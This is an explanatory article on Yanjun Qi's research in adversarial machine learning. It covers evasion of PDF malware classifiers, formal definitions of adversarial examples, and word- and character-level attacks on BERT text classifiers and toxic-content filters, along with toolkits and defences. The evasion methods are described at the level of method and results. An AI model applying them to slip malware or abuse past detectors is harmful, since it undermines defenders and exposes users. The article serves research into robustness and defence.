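# Yanjun Qi's research on adversarial robustness as a security problem

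## The adaptive adversary: Qi's programme and the PDF malware study

Yanjun Qi is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. Much of her work is in adversarial machine learning, the study of how learning systems behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. A system that classifies its test data almost perfectly may still go wrong on an input that a person has altered, often only slightly, to make it fail. Qi and her co-authors have mostly treated this as a computer security problem, so they start with an attacker who has a goal and can try again.

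Qi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 2008 doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, on networks of interacting proteins, and five years at NEC Labs America before she moved to Virginia in 2013. She has been an associate professor there since August 2019. After a year as a data scholar at the US National Institutes of Health, she went on leave in January 2022 to work at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Since February 2025 she has held the Virginia post while also working as an Amazon Scholar.

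Qi's descriptions of her research have changed. Around 2017 her group presented it as making machine learning secure, through automated ways to predict how well a system would withstand people trying to evade it and general methods for hardening it. By about 2021 the subject was language. In *Dr Qi's Invited Talks on textattack*, Qi pointed to text-processing systems in healthcare, law, e-commerce and social media, and called it essential to understand how they stand up to "adaptive adversaries". The 2025 CV describes the research as "trustworthy Generative AI", a looser term than "secure" because it doesn't imply an attacker. Even so, several of the newest entries in the publication list concern attacks on language models. The adaptive adversary is still the common thread in the work, and a 2016 study of malicious PDF files sets out the idea most plainly.

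### How an attacker changes the data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes; a malware classifier sorts files into malicious and benign. It works from features, which are measured properties of the input, such as a file's size or number of pages. In training, an algorithm looks for a rule over those features that makes few mistakes on examples whose class people already know. Training doesn't guarantee few mistakes on future files without the assumption that they come from the same distribution as the training files.

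The assumption fails for malware because the classifier itself gives people a motive to break it. Attackers whose files no longer get through will write different ones. A test accuracy of 99.9 per cent is measured on malware that was not written to beat that classifier, so it gives little idea of how the classifier will perform on malware that is. More data will not solve this, because nobody can collect in advance the malware that people will write in response.

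An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained model misclassify an input without changing its training data. How serious such an attack is depends on its threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For instance, an attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the model.

### The 2016 study

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, implemented this attacker as a program. Qi and David Evans, a security researcher at Virginia, jointly advised Weilin Xu, then a doctoral student, and the credit belongs to all three. On her CV, Qi marks the papers done under her primary supervision, and this one is unmarked.

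The attacker in the PDF malware study has a malicious PDF that the classifier detects, and wants a version that does the same harm but evades detection. The attacker has only black-box access to the classifier, but receives a score for how malicious each submitted file looks, where a real service might return only a verdict. The attacker also has some harmless PDFs and knows roughly what kind of features the classifier uses.

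The program makes copies of the file and alters each at random, removing parts or inserting parts from the harmless documents. It opens every copy in a sandbox, a sealed virtual machine with a PDF reader, and checks whether the copy still makes the same network connections as the original. The sandbox is the study's oracle, the means of determining whether a file is really malicious. The classifier then scores the copies. The program discards those that no longer work as malware, keeps the ones the classifier rates least suspicious, and alters them again, repeating the cycle until a copy is both harmful and rated benign. When it moves to the next file, it tries changes that worked on earlier files early in the search.

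The sandbox sets the study apart from much of the earlier work, in which researchers edited lists of feature values without producing a file that anyone could open. Malware often still works after some content is removed from the file, but earlier studies tended to assume that removing anything would break it and that attackers could therefore only add content.

Xu and colleagues attacked two of the leading PDF classifiers of the time, Hidost and an open reimplementation of PDFrate. PDFrate uses a large set of decision trees and scores a file by the share that classify it as malicious. A score above 0.5 counts as malware. Its features are mostly counts, sizes and positions. Hidost checks which of 6,087 selected paths occur in a PDF's object tree, and its designers built it to resist evasion. In the designers' own toughest test, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to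 30 out of 5,000.

Xu and colleagues selected 500 seeds, or starting points, from an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs. Most files were excluded because only 1,414 produced visible network activity in the sandbox they used. They also required both classifiers to detect the unaltered file, which removed most of the rest, since Hidost detected only 502 of 1,384. The 500 seeds exploit only two vulnerabilities in Adobe's reader, so they are less varied than one might expect from a sample of that size.

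The search found evasive versions of all 500 seeds against both classifiers. On one desktop PC, it took about 16 minutes per seed for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost, even though Hidost was the one its designers had hardened. The sandbox took up most of that time. Of the 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, 761 only added content, the kind of attack its designers believed it could withstand.

One file shows how this happens. PDFrate gave the original a score of 0.998, near certainty that it was malicious. After the program inserted some pages from a harmless document, the score fell to 0.43, though the file still did the same harm. The change that affected the score most was the increase in fonts from 0 to 70. Most malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts, because their creators saw no point in adding text to a document meant only to run an exploit, while almost all real documents have them.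 Xu and colleagues call such features superficial because they correlate with malice in the training data but play no part in doing harm, so an attacker can change them without weakening the attack.

Some variants also evaded a classifier that the search had never queried. Those made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds, while those made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2. This is because altering a document's structure also changes the counts and sizes that PDFrate uses, but padding the counts barely affects the paths that Hidost uses. Somebody with a private copy of Hidost could therefore have evaded PDFrate for more than three-quarters of the seeds without sending PDFrate any test files.

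The setting favours the attacker because the classifier reveals its scores and never changes, however many odd-looking variants it receives. Xu and colleagues stress that if a random search can evade a classifier, a determined person can too. But surviving the search doesn't show that a classifier is robust, since a cleverer attacker may make changes that a random search would never find.

Xu and colleagues warned that if the classifier learns from the files it receives, an attacker could feed it misleading examples, a tactic called poisoning. Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured the effect for Windows malware in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. When mislabelled adversarial files made up 0.5 per cent of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent.

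### Hiding the score

The search relies on the classifier's score, so the obvious defence is to hide the score. Xu and colleagues thought this might make their method infeasible, but doubted it would do much against an attacker who could practise on a similar classifier. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) tested this defence on the same 500 seeds in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, where the attacker learns only whether the detector accepts or rejects a file.

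An attacker who sees only "reject" cannot tell whether the last change to a file helped. Dang and colleagues therefore keep altering a file at random and count how many changes it takes before the sandbox shows that the malware has stopped working, and how many before the detector accepts the file. At first the malware breaks too early. In one typical file it broke after 42 changes, while the detector accepted the file only after 60. The search uses the gap between the two counts as a score and favours files in which it is shrinking. The attack succeeds once the detector accepts a file before the malware breaks. This method also beat both classifiers on all 500 seeds. Against Hidost it took about five minutes per file, compared with 6.7 hours for blind trial and error.

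A stricter threshold reduced evasion more than secrecy did. When PDFrate flagged everything above 0.35 instead of 0.5, and queries were capped at 2,500 per seed, the evasion rate fell to 35 per cent. The 2016 method reached 26 per cent, even with access to the scores. PDFrate's developers had reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly affected ordinary accuracy, so the stricter setting would probably lose little accuracy. Hidost benefited less, with 62 per cent still evading detection under a stricter setting. Most evasive files also took hundreds of queries to find, many of them similar, so a service that monitored for such streams might detect the attack.

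### Can surface features ever be robust?

Xu and colleagues suspected that all the features in both classifiers were superficial, and that lasting robustness would need features closer to what a file does when someone opens it.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the question using the 2016 search program. They first found that a bug had made the program evaluate the wrong feature vectors. With the bug fixed, the original Hidost withstood 16 per cent of attacks rather than 0. The reported evasion rate for that classifier should therefore be nearer 84 per cent than 100, but the conclusion still holds.

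Surface features then did better than the 2016 paper had suggested. Tong and colleagues took a version of PDFrate that withstood 2 per cent of attacks and replaced each numerical feature with a yes or no, according to whether the number was zero, so that seventy fonts counted the same as one. The modified classifier withstood all the attacks. They also tried adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the classifier, adds the successful evasions to the training data, retrains it and repeats the process. Ten rounds raised the share of attacks that the original Hidost withstood from 16 to 96 per cent.

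That robustness was narrow. Against MalGAN, an attack in which a neural network learns which features to add, the robustness of most of the classifiers trained on the 2016 attack fell to 0. Tong and colleagues then tried using conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. They found 8 among the roughly 6,000 features of the original Hidost. A classifier that used only those 8 withstood the 2016 search every time, but it classified files poorly. A classifier that only checked whether the file contained JavaScript also withstood every search, but it flagged 4 per cent of harmless files and missed 14 per cent of malicious ones. Conserved features were also vulnerable, since a custom attack on a flaw in PDFrate's feature extraction defeated the classifier that relied on them alone.

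The conserved features were more useful in training. Tong and colleagues kept all the features and trained against a simulated attacker who could change any except the conserved ones. Trained this way, the original Hidost scored 87 per cent against the 2016 search, somewhat below the specialised training, but 100 per cent against MalGAN. The pessimism of 2016 therefore looks overdone if it meant that no classifier built on such features could withstand that search, but it holds up better as a warning about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

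Making a classifier robust can also increase false alarms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, report that when Xu and colleagues retrained a classifier on adversarial files, its false positive rate rose as high as 85 per cent. Tong and colleagues saw hardly any loss from retraining on the 2016 attack, so the outcome must depend heavily on the retraining method. Adversarial training estimates the worst an attacker can do by running attacks. Chen and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on it, which lets them guarantee that no attacker can change the verdict on a file through a defined class of changes, such as inserting anything into one branch of the PDF's tree. This guarantee held for an average of 92.27 per cent of malicious test files, at a false positive rate of 0.56 per cent. An attacker who makes changes outside the defined class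 can still evade detection, but in one of their tests needed up to 21 times as many alterations.

Researchers have since begun to develop the deeper features called for in the 2016 paper. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) translate each object in a PDF into something like assembly language, encode the result with a language model, and classify the whole graph of references between objects. Their best classifier had a false positive rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with 4.96 per cent for the conserved-feature classifier of Tong and colleagues on the same data. It also detected every file in an attack that plants malicious code inside harmless documents.

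On a newer and more varied collection, the false positive rate was about 4.8 per cent, still well below the older classifier's 12.6 per cent but far above the earlier figure of 0.07 per cent. The planting attack does not take into account the classifier it faces. Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, but those edit the graph and not the file, so it is unclear how many of the results correspond to a working PDF. They did not run the 2016 search. The classifier has not yet been tested by the standard that Xu, Qi and Evans set, which requires an attacker who adapts and whose files still do harm.

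Results are similar outside PDFs. Košťál and Jureček evaded EMBER, a standard research classifier for Windows programs, in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, lists adversarial training among the few defences with a consistent record, while *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) concludes that adversarial training designed around image attacks does not carry over to malware. The two findings are compatible if the defence depends on training on the right attack, which the MalGAN result also suggests.

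In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real adversaries using the gradient-based attacks common in the research literature; cruder methods are usually easier. The 2016 search needs no gradients and can run on a desktop PC, given enough time. Its source archive also held some evidence of adaptation by hand. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt the files in a standard form, 19 turned out to be copies of others, which they took as a sign that malware authors had been trying to confuse the scanners.

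Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, found a case where the academic attack was the easy route. Gmail used a small neural network, Magika, to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right scanner. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90 per cent of cases, so malware could go to a scanner not built to detect it. With Gmail's permission, they confirmed that such files could get past the entire system. Google had published the model, so attackers were not limited to black-box access. Gmail now uses a new defence, which assumes that the defender can keep a small set of secrets. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues aim to make attacks on the model difficult enough that it is no longer the easiest part of the system to attack, and do not claim to have removed the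 vulnerability.

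## What counts as an adversarial example

Xu, Qi and Evans counted an altered PDF as a success if it still did harm in the sandbox and the classifier rated it benign. They did not ask how far the file had moved from the original. Most research on adversarial examples does ask, because it grew out of work on images, where the aim was to fool a model with a change that people would not notice. On the usual definition, an attacker starts from an input x and looks for another input x′ such that

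f(x) ≠ f(x′) and Δ(x, x′) < ε

where f is the model, Δ measures the difference between the two inputs, and ε is the largest difference allowed. For images, Δ is often the largest change to any single pixel. The definition is still standard for text, too: *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states it with a "proxy distance measure" standing in for human perception.

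Which inputs count as adversarial examples depends on the choice of distance measure Δ and threshold ε. Pixel distance is convenient, but people don't judge images pixel by pixel. Someone reading a handwritten digit ignores the background, so a large change there may make no difference, while one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7.

### Letting the oracle decide

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the oracle should decide what counts as small. They presented the work in the workshop track of ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2017. In their account the classifier f₁ and the oracle f₂ both work in two steps. Each extracts features from the input (g₁ and g₂) and then makes a simple decision based on those features. Each also has its own measure of distance between inputs, d₁ or d₂, which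 applies to the extracted features and not to the raw input. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), so the classifier's answer changes;
- f₂(x) = f₂(x′), so the oracle's answer stays the same;
- d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂, so the two inputs are close in the oracle's feature space.

One of their examples is a spam email with extra words in a font too small to see. The added words change the raw text a good deal but hardly change what a human reader sees. The definition leaves out the opposite error, in which an edit reverses the meaning of a text but the model's answer stays the same. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) treats this as an attack in its own right.

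Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same answer to two inputs that the oracle considers close and puts in the same class:

P( f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ) > 1 − η

where η is a small tolerance. Their main result, Theorem 4.4, applies to classifiers that are "continuous almost everywhere", which means roughly that inputs close together in the classifier's own feature space get the same answer. Such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if, for all x and x′,

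d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ⇒ d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′)) < δ₁

Under this formula, any two inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the classifier. Wang and colleagues call the classifier's topology "finer" than the oracle's, but their appendix defines the word the opposite way, so the formula is the better guide.

A corollary is that a classifier that uses all the oracle's features and at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is, because an attacker can change the extra feature without the oracle detecting any difference.

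Suppose each input has two features, a and b. The oracle labels an input by the sign of a, while the classifier uses the sign of a + b. If a and b always share a sign in ordinary data, the classifier makes no mistakes on it. For the input (1, 1), both labels are positive. An attacker then changes b to −3. The oracle uses only a, which hasn't changed, so its label stays positive and the distance between the two inputs is zero in its feature space. The classifier's sum falls from 2 to −2, so its label becomes negative. The attacker can do this from any starting point by giving b the opposite sign to a and a larger magnitude. The distance measured on the raw input would be 4, which might well disqualify the example.

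Wang and colleagues caution that a strong-robust classifier is not necessarily a good one. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is strong-robust but useless. More generally, a classifier that lacks some of the oracle's features and adds none of its own will be robust but inaccurate.

### What the theorem assumes

The definition requires an oracle that makes no mistakes, and Wang and colleagues leave noisy oracles to future work. It also requires a known distance d₂, which is harder to obtain than a label. A sandbox can determine whether a PDF is malicious, but not how far apart two PDFs are. For images, Wang and colleagues cite evidence from neuroscience that the brain turns an image into successively more useful representations before making a fairly simple decision. This evidence supports the two-step picture but doesn't provide a formula for the distance.

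The probability in the definition also depends on a distribution of inputs, which they don't specify. In ordinary data, a and b always share a sign, so any two inputs with the same oracle label get the same classifier label, and the classifier in the example counts as strong-robust. The distribution therefore has to include inputs that an attacker could construct. Even then, a high probability over random pairs is weak protection against someone who picks the pair deliberately.

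The theorem needs a stronger form of continuity than the appendix defines. In the appendix, almost every input has some distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, and that distance can shrink to nothing near the boundary between classes. Ordinary classifiers usually satisfy this, but the theorem relies on one fixed distance for all inputs. In the example, (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are almost identical and get different answers, so a fixed distance works only if no inputs fall in a gap between the classes. Wang and colleagues argue that points on the boundary have probability zero. This is true of points exactly on it, but not of pairs of nearby points on opposite sides. If inputs can fall anywhere in a continuous space, such as the one they use for rescaled images, only a constant classifier satisfies the fixed-distance version.

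A separate problem is that the proof of the theorem's "only if" half wrongly assumes that two inputs far apart in the classifier's feature space must get different answers. For example, a classifier that extracts both a and b but decides by the sign of a alone agrees with the oracle on every input. It therefore has no adversarial examples, yet the corollary implies that it isn't strong-robust. The same problem arises with the constant classifier if it extracts any features before ignoring them.

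The corollary could be repaired by counting only the features that an attacker can change enough to alter the answer. It would then mean that an attacker can fool a classifier whose answer depends on something the oracle ignores, which is nearly the definition of an adversarial example. Given fixed-distance continuity, the "if" half follows in just two steps. Inputs that are close for the oracle are close for the classifier, and inputs that are close for the classifier get the same answer. The theorem therefore adds little to the definition, which is more useful because it directs attention to the features a classifier relies on, such as the font counts that helped detect malicious PDFs.

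This definition is hard to apply, though, as Wang and colleagues' own experiments show. To measure robustness on images, they went back to using the largest change in any pixel as a stand-in for d₂. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, random changes of 10 brightness levels out of 255 left one network's accuracy at about 94 per cent, but changes of the same size chosen to cause errors reduced it to 21 per cent. Following the theorem, they then trained the network to extract similar features from an image and a slightly perturbed copy. Accuracy under attack rose to 66 per cent, with no loss on unaltered images. On handwritten digits, ordinary adversarial training did slightly better than their method. Both tests used a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient, so the results don't show how well the trained networks would withstand an adaptive attack.

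### Text, where every change is visible

Changing an image by a few brightness levels can be invisible, but any change to a sentence is visible when compared with the original. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin, Qi and colleagues, 2018) measures changes to text by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The paper's attack, DeepWordBug, first estimates how much each word matters, for instance by replacing it with an unknown word and checking how much the classifier's score changes. It then misspells the words that matter most. A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and treats every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so one wrong letter can make a word unknown to the classifier even though a person would still recognise it.

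With up to 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug reduced the accuracy of a word-based network by 68 per cent on average across eight datasets. On a set of news items, accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 25 per cent, but those items average only 41 words, so 30 one-letter edits can alter nearly three-quarters of the words. In one altered email, "texas gas system" became "texma gsa ststem". A spelling corrector raised accuracy from 12 to 75 per cent against single-letter substitutions, but when the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy recovered only to 34 per cent.

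Gao and colleagues anticipated the objection that people can see such changes. They replied that readers still understand the text the same way, so its correct label stays the same. This is the oracle's test, but they supported their claim with published research on reading jumbled words and their own belief that most readers would cope. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that enough misspellings could change the meaning irreversibly. Even a strict limit on edit distance can't rule that out, because changing one letter turns "I do not recommend it" into "I do now recommend it".

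Many later attacks replaced words with synonyms and tried to limit the change in meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that asking people to judge every candidate would be slow and expensive. These attacks therefore use automatic measures of similarity, which may not match people's judgments.

### Asking readers

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues define a successful attack as a change to the input that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a set of constraints. Qi was the senior member of the group, which was based at the University of Virginia. The paper illustrates four kinds of constraint with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

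- *Semantics*: the meaning must stay the same, so "a winter's day" fails.
- *Grammaticality*: the change must not introduce errors, so "Shall I compares thee" fails.
- *Overlap*: the characters must stay similar, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- *Non-suspicion*: a reader should not suspect tampering, so "Am I gonna compare thee" fails.

An attacker may not need all four. Someone submitting a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, but someone sharing a pirated document doesn't need to hide the alterations, because the people who download it know about them and don't mind. Keeping the same meaning also doesn't always keep the same label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

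Morris and colleagues examined two prominent synonym attacks, GeneticAttack and TextFooler, both meant to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people in a study classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues objected to asking about similarity, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten paid online workers rated each of 100 successful examples.

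TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Some of the texts were not adversarial examples. TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the prediction changed from negative to positive. A person might well judge the altered reviews differently too, in which case the attack has changed the correct label and the classifier has made no error.

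Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search procedure. It rejects any text in which the grammar checker finds new errors, and it requires greater similarity between each word and its replacement and between the original and altered sentences. Both similarity scores compare numerical representations of the text and have a maximum of 1. TextFooler had accepted word similarities as low as 0.5, but they used ratings from people to set the minimum at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They ran the attacks on BERT, a widely used language model, trained separately for each dataset.

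| Dataset | Task | Meaning preserved (1–5): TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Attack success: TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Inference between sentences | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Inference between sentences | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

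Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The Yelp examples still scored just below the required rating of 4, and judges could pick out altered film-review sentences 59 per cent of the time. The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it raised success to between 53 and 87 per cent, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

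Much of the reported weakness of these classifiers therefore came from counting invalid examples. Valid ones may still be more common than the last column suggests, because a threshold chosen to bring the average rating up to 4 will also reject some good substitutions, and the search tried only synonyms. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle whole-sentence paraphrases that keep the meaning. Some invalid examples may also pass as valid, because an automatic measure of similarity is itself a model that an attack can fool. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explores this by attacking the constraints directly.

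The readers also often disagreed with one another, unlike the noise-free oracle of the 2016 theory. On average, only about five of the ten readers chose the most common rating for a text, or 5.6 for the stricter examples. A text can average 4 even when some readers think its meaning has changed, so whether it counts as an adversarial example depends partly on how one combines their ratings.

### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

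In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues, a group centred on Tsinghua University, argued that most of this research had misunderstood the attacker. Someone posting abuse wants the message to get past the filter and still be abusive, even if readers can see that it has been tampered with. In one of their examples, a synonym attack replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", while a realistic attacker put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already called synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spam and social media.

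Chen and colleagues give top priority to fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries. Keeping the changes small and the text fluent and grammatical comes second. They assume that the attacker has no expertise in language processing and sees only whether the detector accepts a message. They built ROCKET to simulate such attackers. It adds distracting words, then randomly inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters. They tested it against BERT on Advbench, their collection of ten datasets covering misinformation, disinformation, toxic text, spam and leaks of sensitive information.

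On one set of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72 per cent of the time with about 19 queries per text, while TextFooler succeeded 10 per cent of the time with 78. Human judges scored how well each attack preserved the harmful meaning of toxic texts, and ROCKET got 1.98 out of 2 and TextFooler 0.87. DeepWordBug got 1.45 at a mild setting and 1.03 at a stronger one, which supports Vijayaraghavan's worry about excessive misspelling. But ROCKET succeeded only 1.1 and 6.5 per cent of the time on the two spam datasets, so crude methods aren't enough against every filter.

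The disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Morris and colleagues is narrower than the title suggests. They disagree about which requirement to give up when an attacker can't satisfy them all. Both groups insist on preserving meaning, and both found that synonym attacks often fail to. Morris and colleagues had also said that the other constraints depend on the attacker's situation, and in their example of a pirated document, the reader doesn't object to visible changes. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

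Their objection fits threat models in which an automatic filter is the only obstacle and the reader is either a willing recipient or someone the attacker just wants to insult. Abuse on social media is the clearest case, and an employee smuggling confidential information to an accomplice is another. The PDF attack is similar, since the malware works whether or not the file looks odd. The objection is much weaker when the attacker has to deceive a person, as with fake reviews and fake news, even though Advbench includes both. It is also weaker when human moderators check what the filter lets through. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people, found existing text attacks impractical in settings that involve people, and argued that human perception should be a main criterion.

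Researchers can use the security datasets without adopting the priorities behind them. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, tests its attack on four of Advbench's detection tasks, but still measures the quality of its examples by their similarity to the original, their fluency and the number of grammatical errors they add.

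## Shared tools and fair tests of attacks and defences

TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points when Morris, Lifland and colleagues tightened its constraints without changing its search method. A success rate therefore means little unless the attack's constraints are known. Until 2020, anyone comparing two attacks on text also had to account for differences in test sentences and target models. Each attack had its own code, if its developers had released any, and papers often left out details needed to reproduce the results.

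TextFooler's developers compared it with GeneticAttack, although the two attacks filtered candidate texts differently. TextFooler used a measure of sentence similarity, while GeneticAttack used a language model to reject unlikely wording. The comparison therefore could not show whether a higher success rate came from a better search or a looser filter.

### Building attacks from shared parts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, presented a free Python toolkit that builds every attack from four parts:

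- a *goal function*, which determines whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by changing the predicted class;
- *constraints*, which determine whether an altered text is valid;
- a *transformation*, which proposes alterations, such as synonyms for a word;
- a *search method*, which queries the model and chooses the alterations to pursue.

One of their examples starts from the film-review phrase "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier rated positive with 99 per cent confidence. TextFooler's goal function is met by any label other than positive. The search deletes each word in turn, measures how far the model's confidence falls, and starts with the word whose deletion lowers it most. The transformation then lists words close to that one in a numerical representation designed to place synonyms near each other. The constraints rule out candidates that are a different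 part of speech or too far from the original in meaning, and they prevent changes to common words such as "by" and "the". "Spotless" meets these constraints, and the classifier rated "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100 per cent confidence, though the phrase means the same.

Researchers can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. For example, they can use a synonym attack on a translation system by giving it a goal function that requires every word of the translation to change.

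Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way, and small details changed the results considerably. GeneticAttack's developers had reported 97 per cent success against one type of network on IMDB film reviews, but the rebuilt version, which checked wording more strictly, reached 73 per cent. BAE, an attack that takes its replacement words from a language model, rose from 73 to 89 per cent success on the same dataset. The toolkit's target network represented words differently, which made it easier to fool.

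Before TextAttack, Qi's research group, QData, built a toolkit for images called EvadeML-Zoo, released in December 2017 with three datasets, trained models and a set of standard attacks. The group has used TextAttack to study search methods and adversarial training, and has adapted it to Chinese. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 3,113 stars and 414 forks (bookmarks and copies on GitHub) for TextAttack. These figures suggest interest in the toolkit but don't measure how many people use it to test systems.

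TextAttack is still maintained in 2026, though slowly. Version 0.3.10 had five first-time contributors, according to QData's *Releases* page, and version 0.3.11 followed more than two years later, in August 2026. TextAttack now lists 21 attacks, the newest from a 2023 paper, and its maintainers still call it "alpha" software. They also advise against comparing the ready-made attacks directly, because each has its own constraints.

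### Separating the search from the constraints

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) held the transformation and constraints fixed to compare search methods fairly. They ran this comparison for three sources of replacement words and counted each method's queries to the model. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network.

Greedy search tries every allowed replacement at every position, keeps the best resulting text and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts in each round. Word importance ranking takes less computation because it ranks the words once and then works down the list. The other two methods each keep a population of 60 altered texts. A genetic algorithm combines the more successful ones, while particle swarm optimisation mixes each text with the best version found so far.

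The table gives results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The query counts are averages per successful attack. Yelp reviews are much longer than the single sentences in MR.

| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking (by deletion) | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
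| Beam search (8 texts kept) | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two, and word importance ranking for longer inputs or when time is short. If the amount of computation doesn't matter, they suggest beam search or particle swarm. The genetic algorithm performed poorly. It beat the widest beam search in only one of 15 settings and used more queries in 11.

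The source of replacement words and the constraints on them affected the success rate more than the search algorithm did. Against BERT on Yelp, greedy search succeeded 39.5 per cent of the time in the most restrictive of the three settings and 93.2 per cent in the least restrictive. In the most restrictive setting, the best algorithm beat the worst by only 17 percentage points. Much of the progress that earlier papers credited to better search algorithms could therefore have come from looser definitions of a valid example. The benchmark doesn't show which of the three settings is right, because nobody rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

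### Training on a cheaper attack

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of adversarial examples, so the amount of computation needed to find them matters. The training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. In an early test with TextAttack, training a small network on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under that attack from 2 to 30 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 77 to 62 per cent.

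Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster synonym attack, A2T, for adversarial training. TextFooler runs the model once for every word it ranks, while A2T uses the gradient of the model's error to measure how sensitive the prediction is to every word in a single pass. A2T also uses a smaller model to check that the altered text is similar to the original. It took about 6,000 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,000 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi trained each model normally for one pass through the data, then for three more passes with added adversarial versions of a fifth of the examples.

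The table shows BERT's results before and after this training.

| Dataset | A2T success | TextFooler success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| MR | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 85.4% → 85.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 90.3% → 90.2% |

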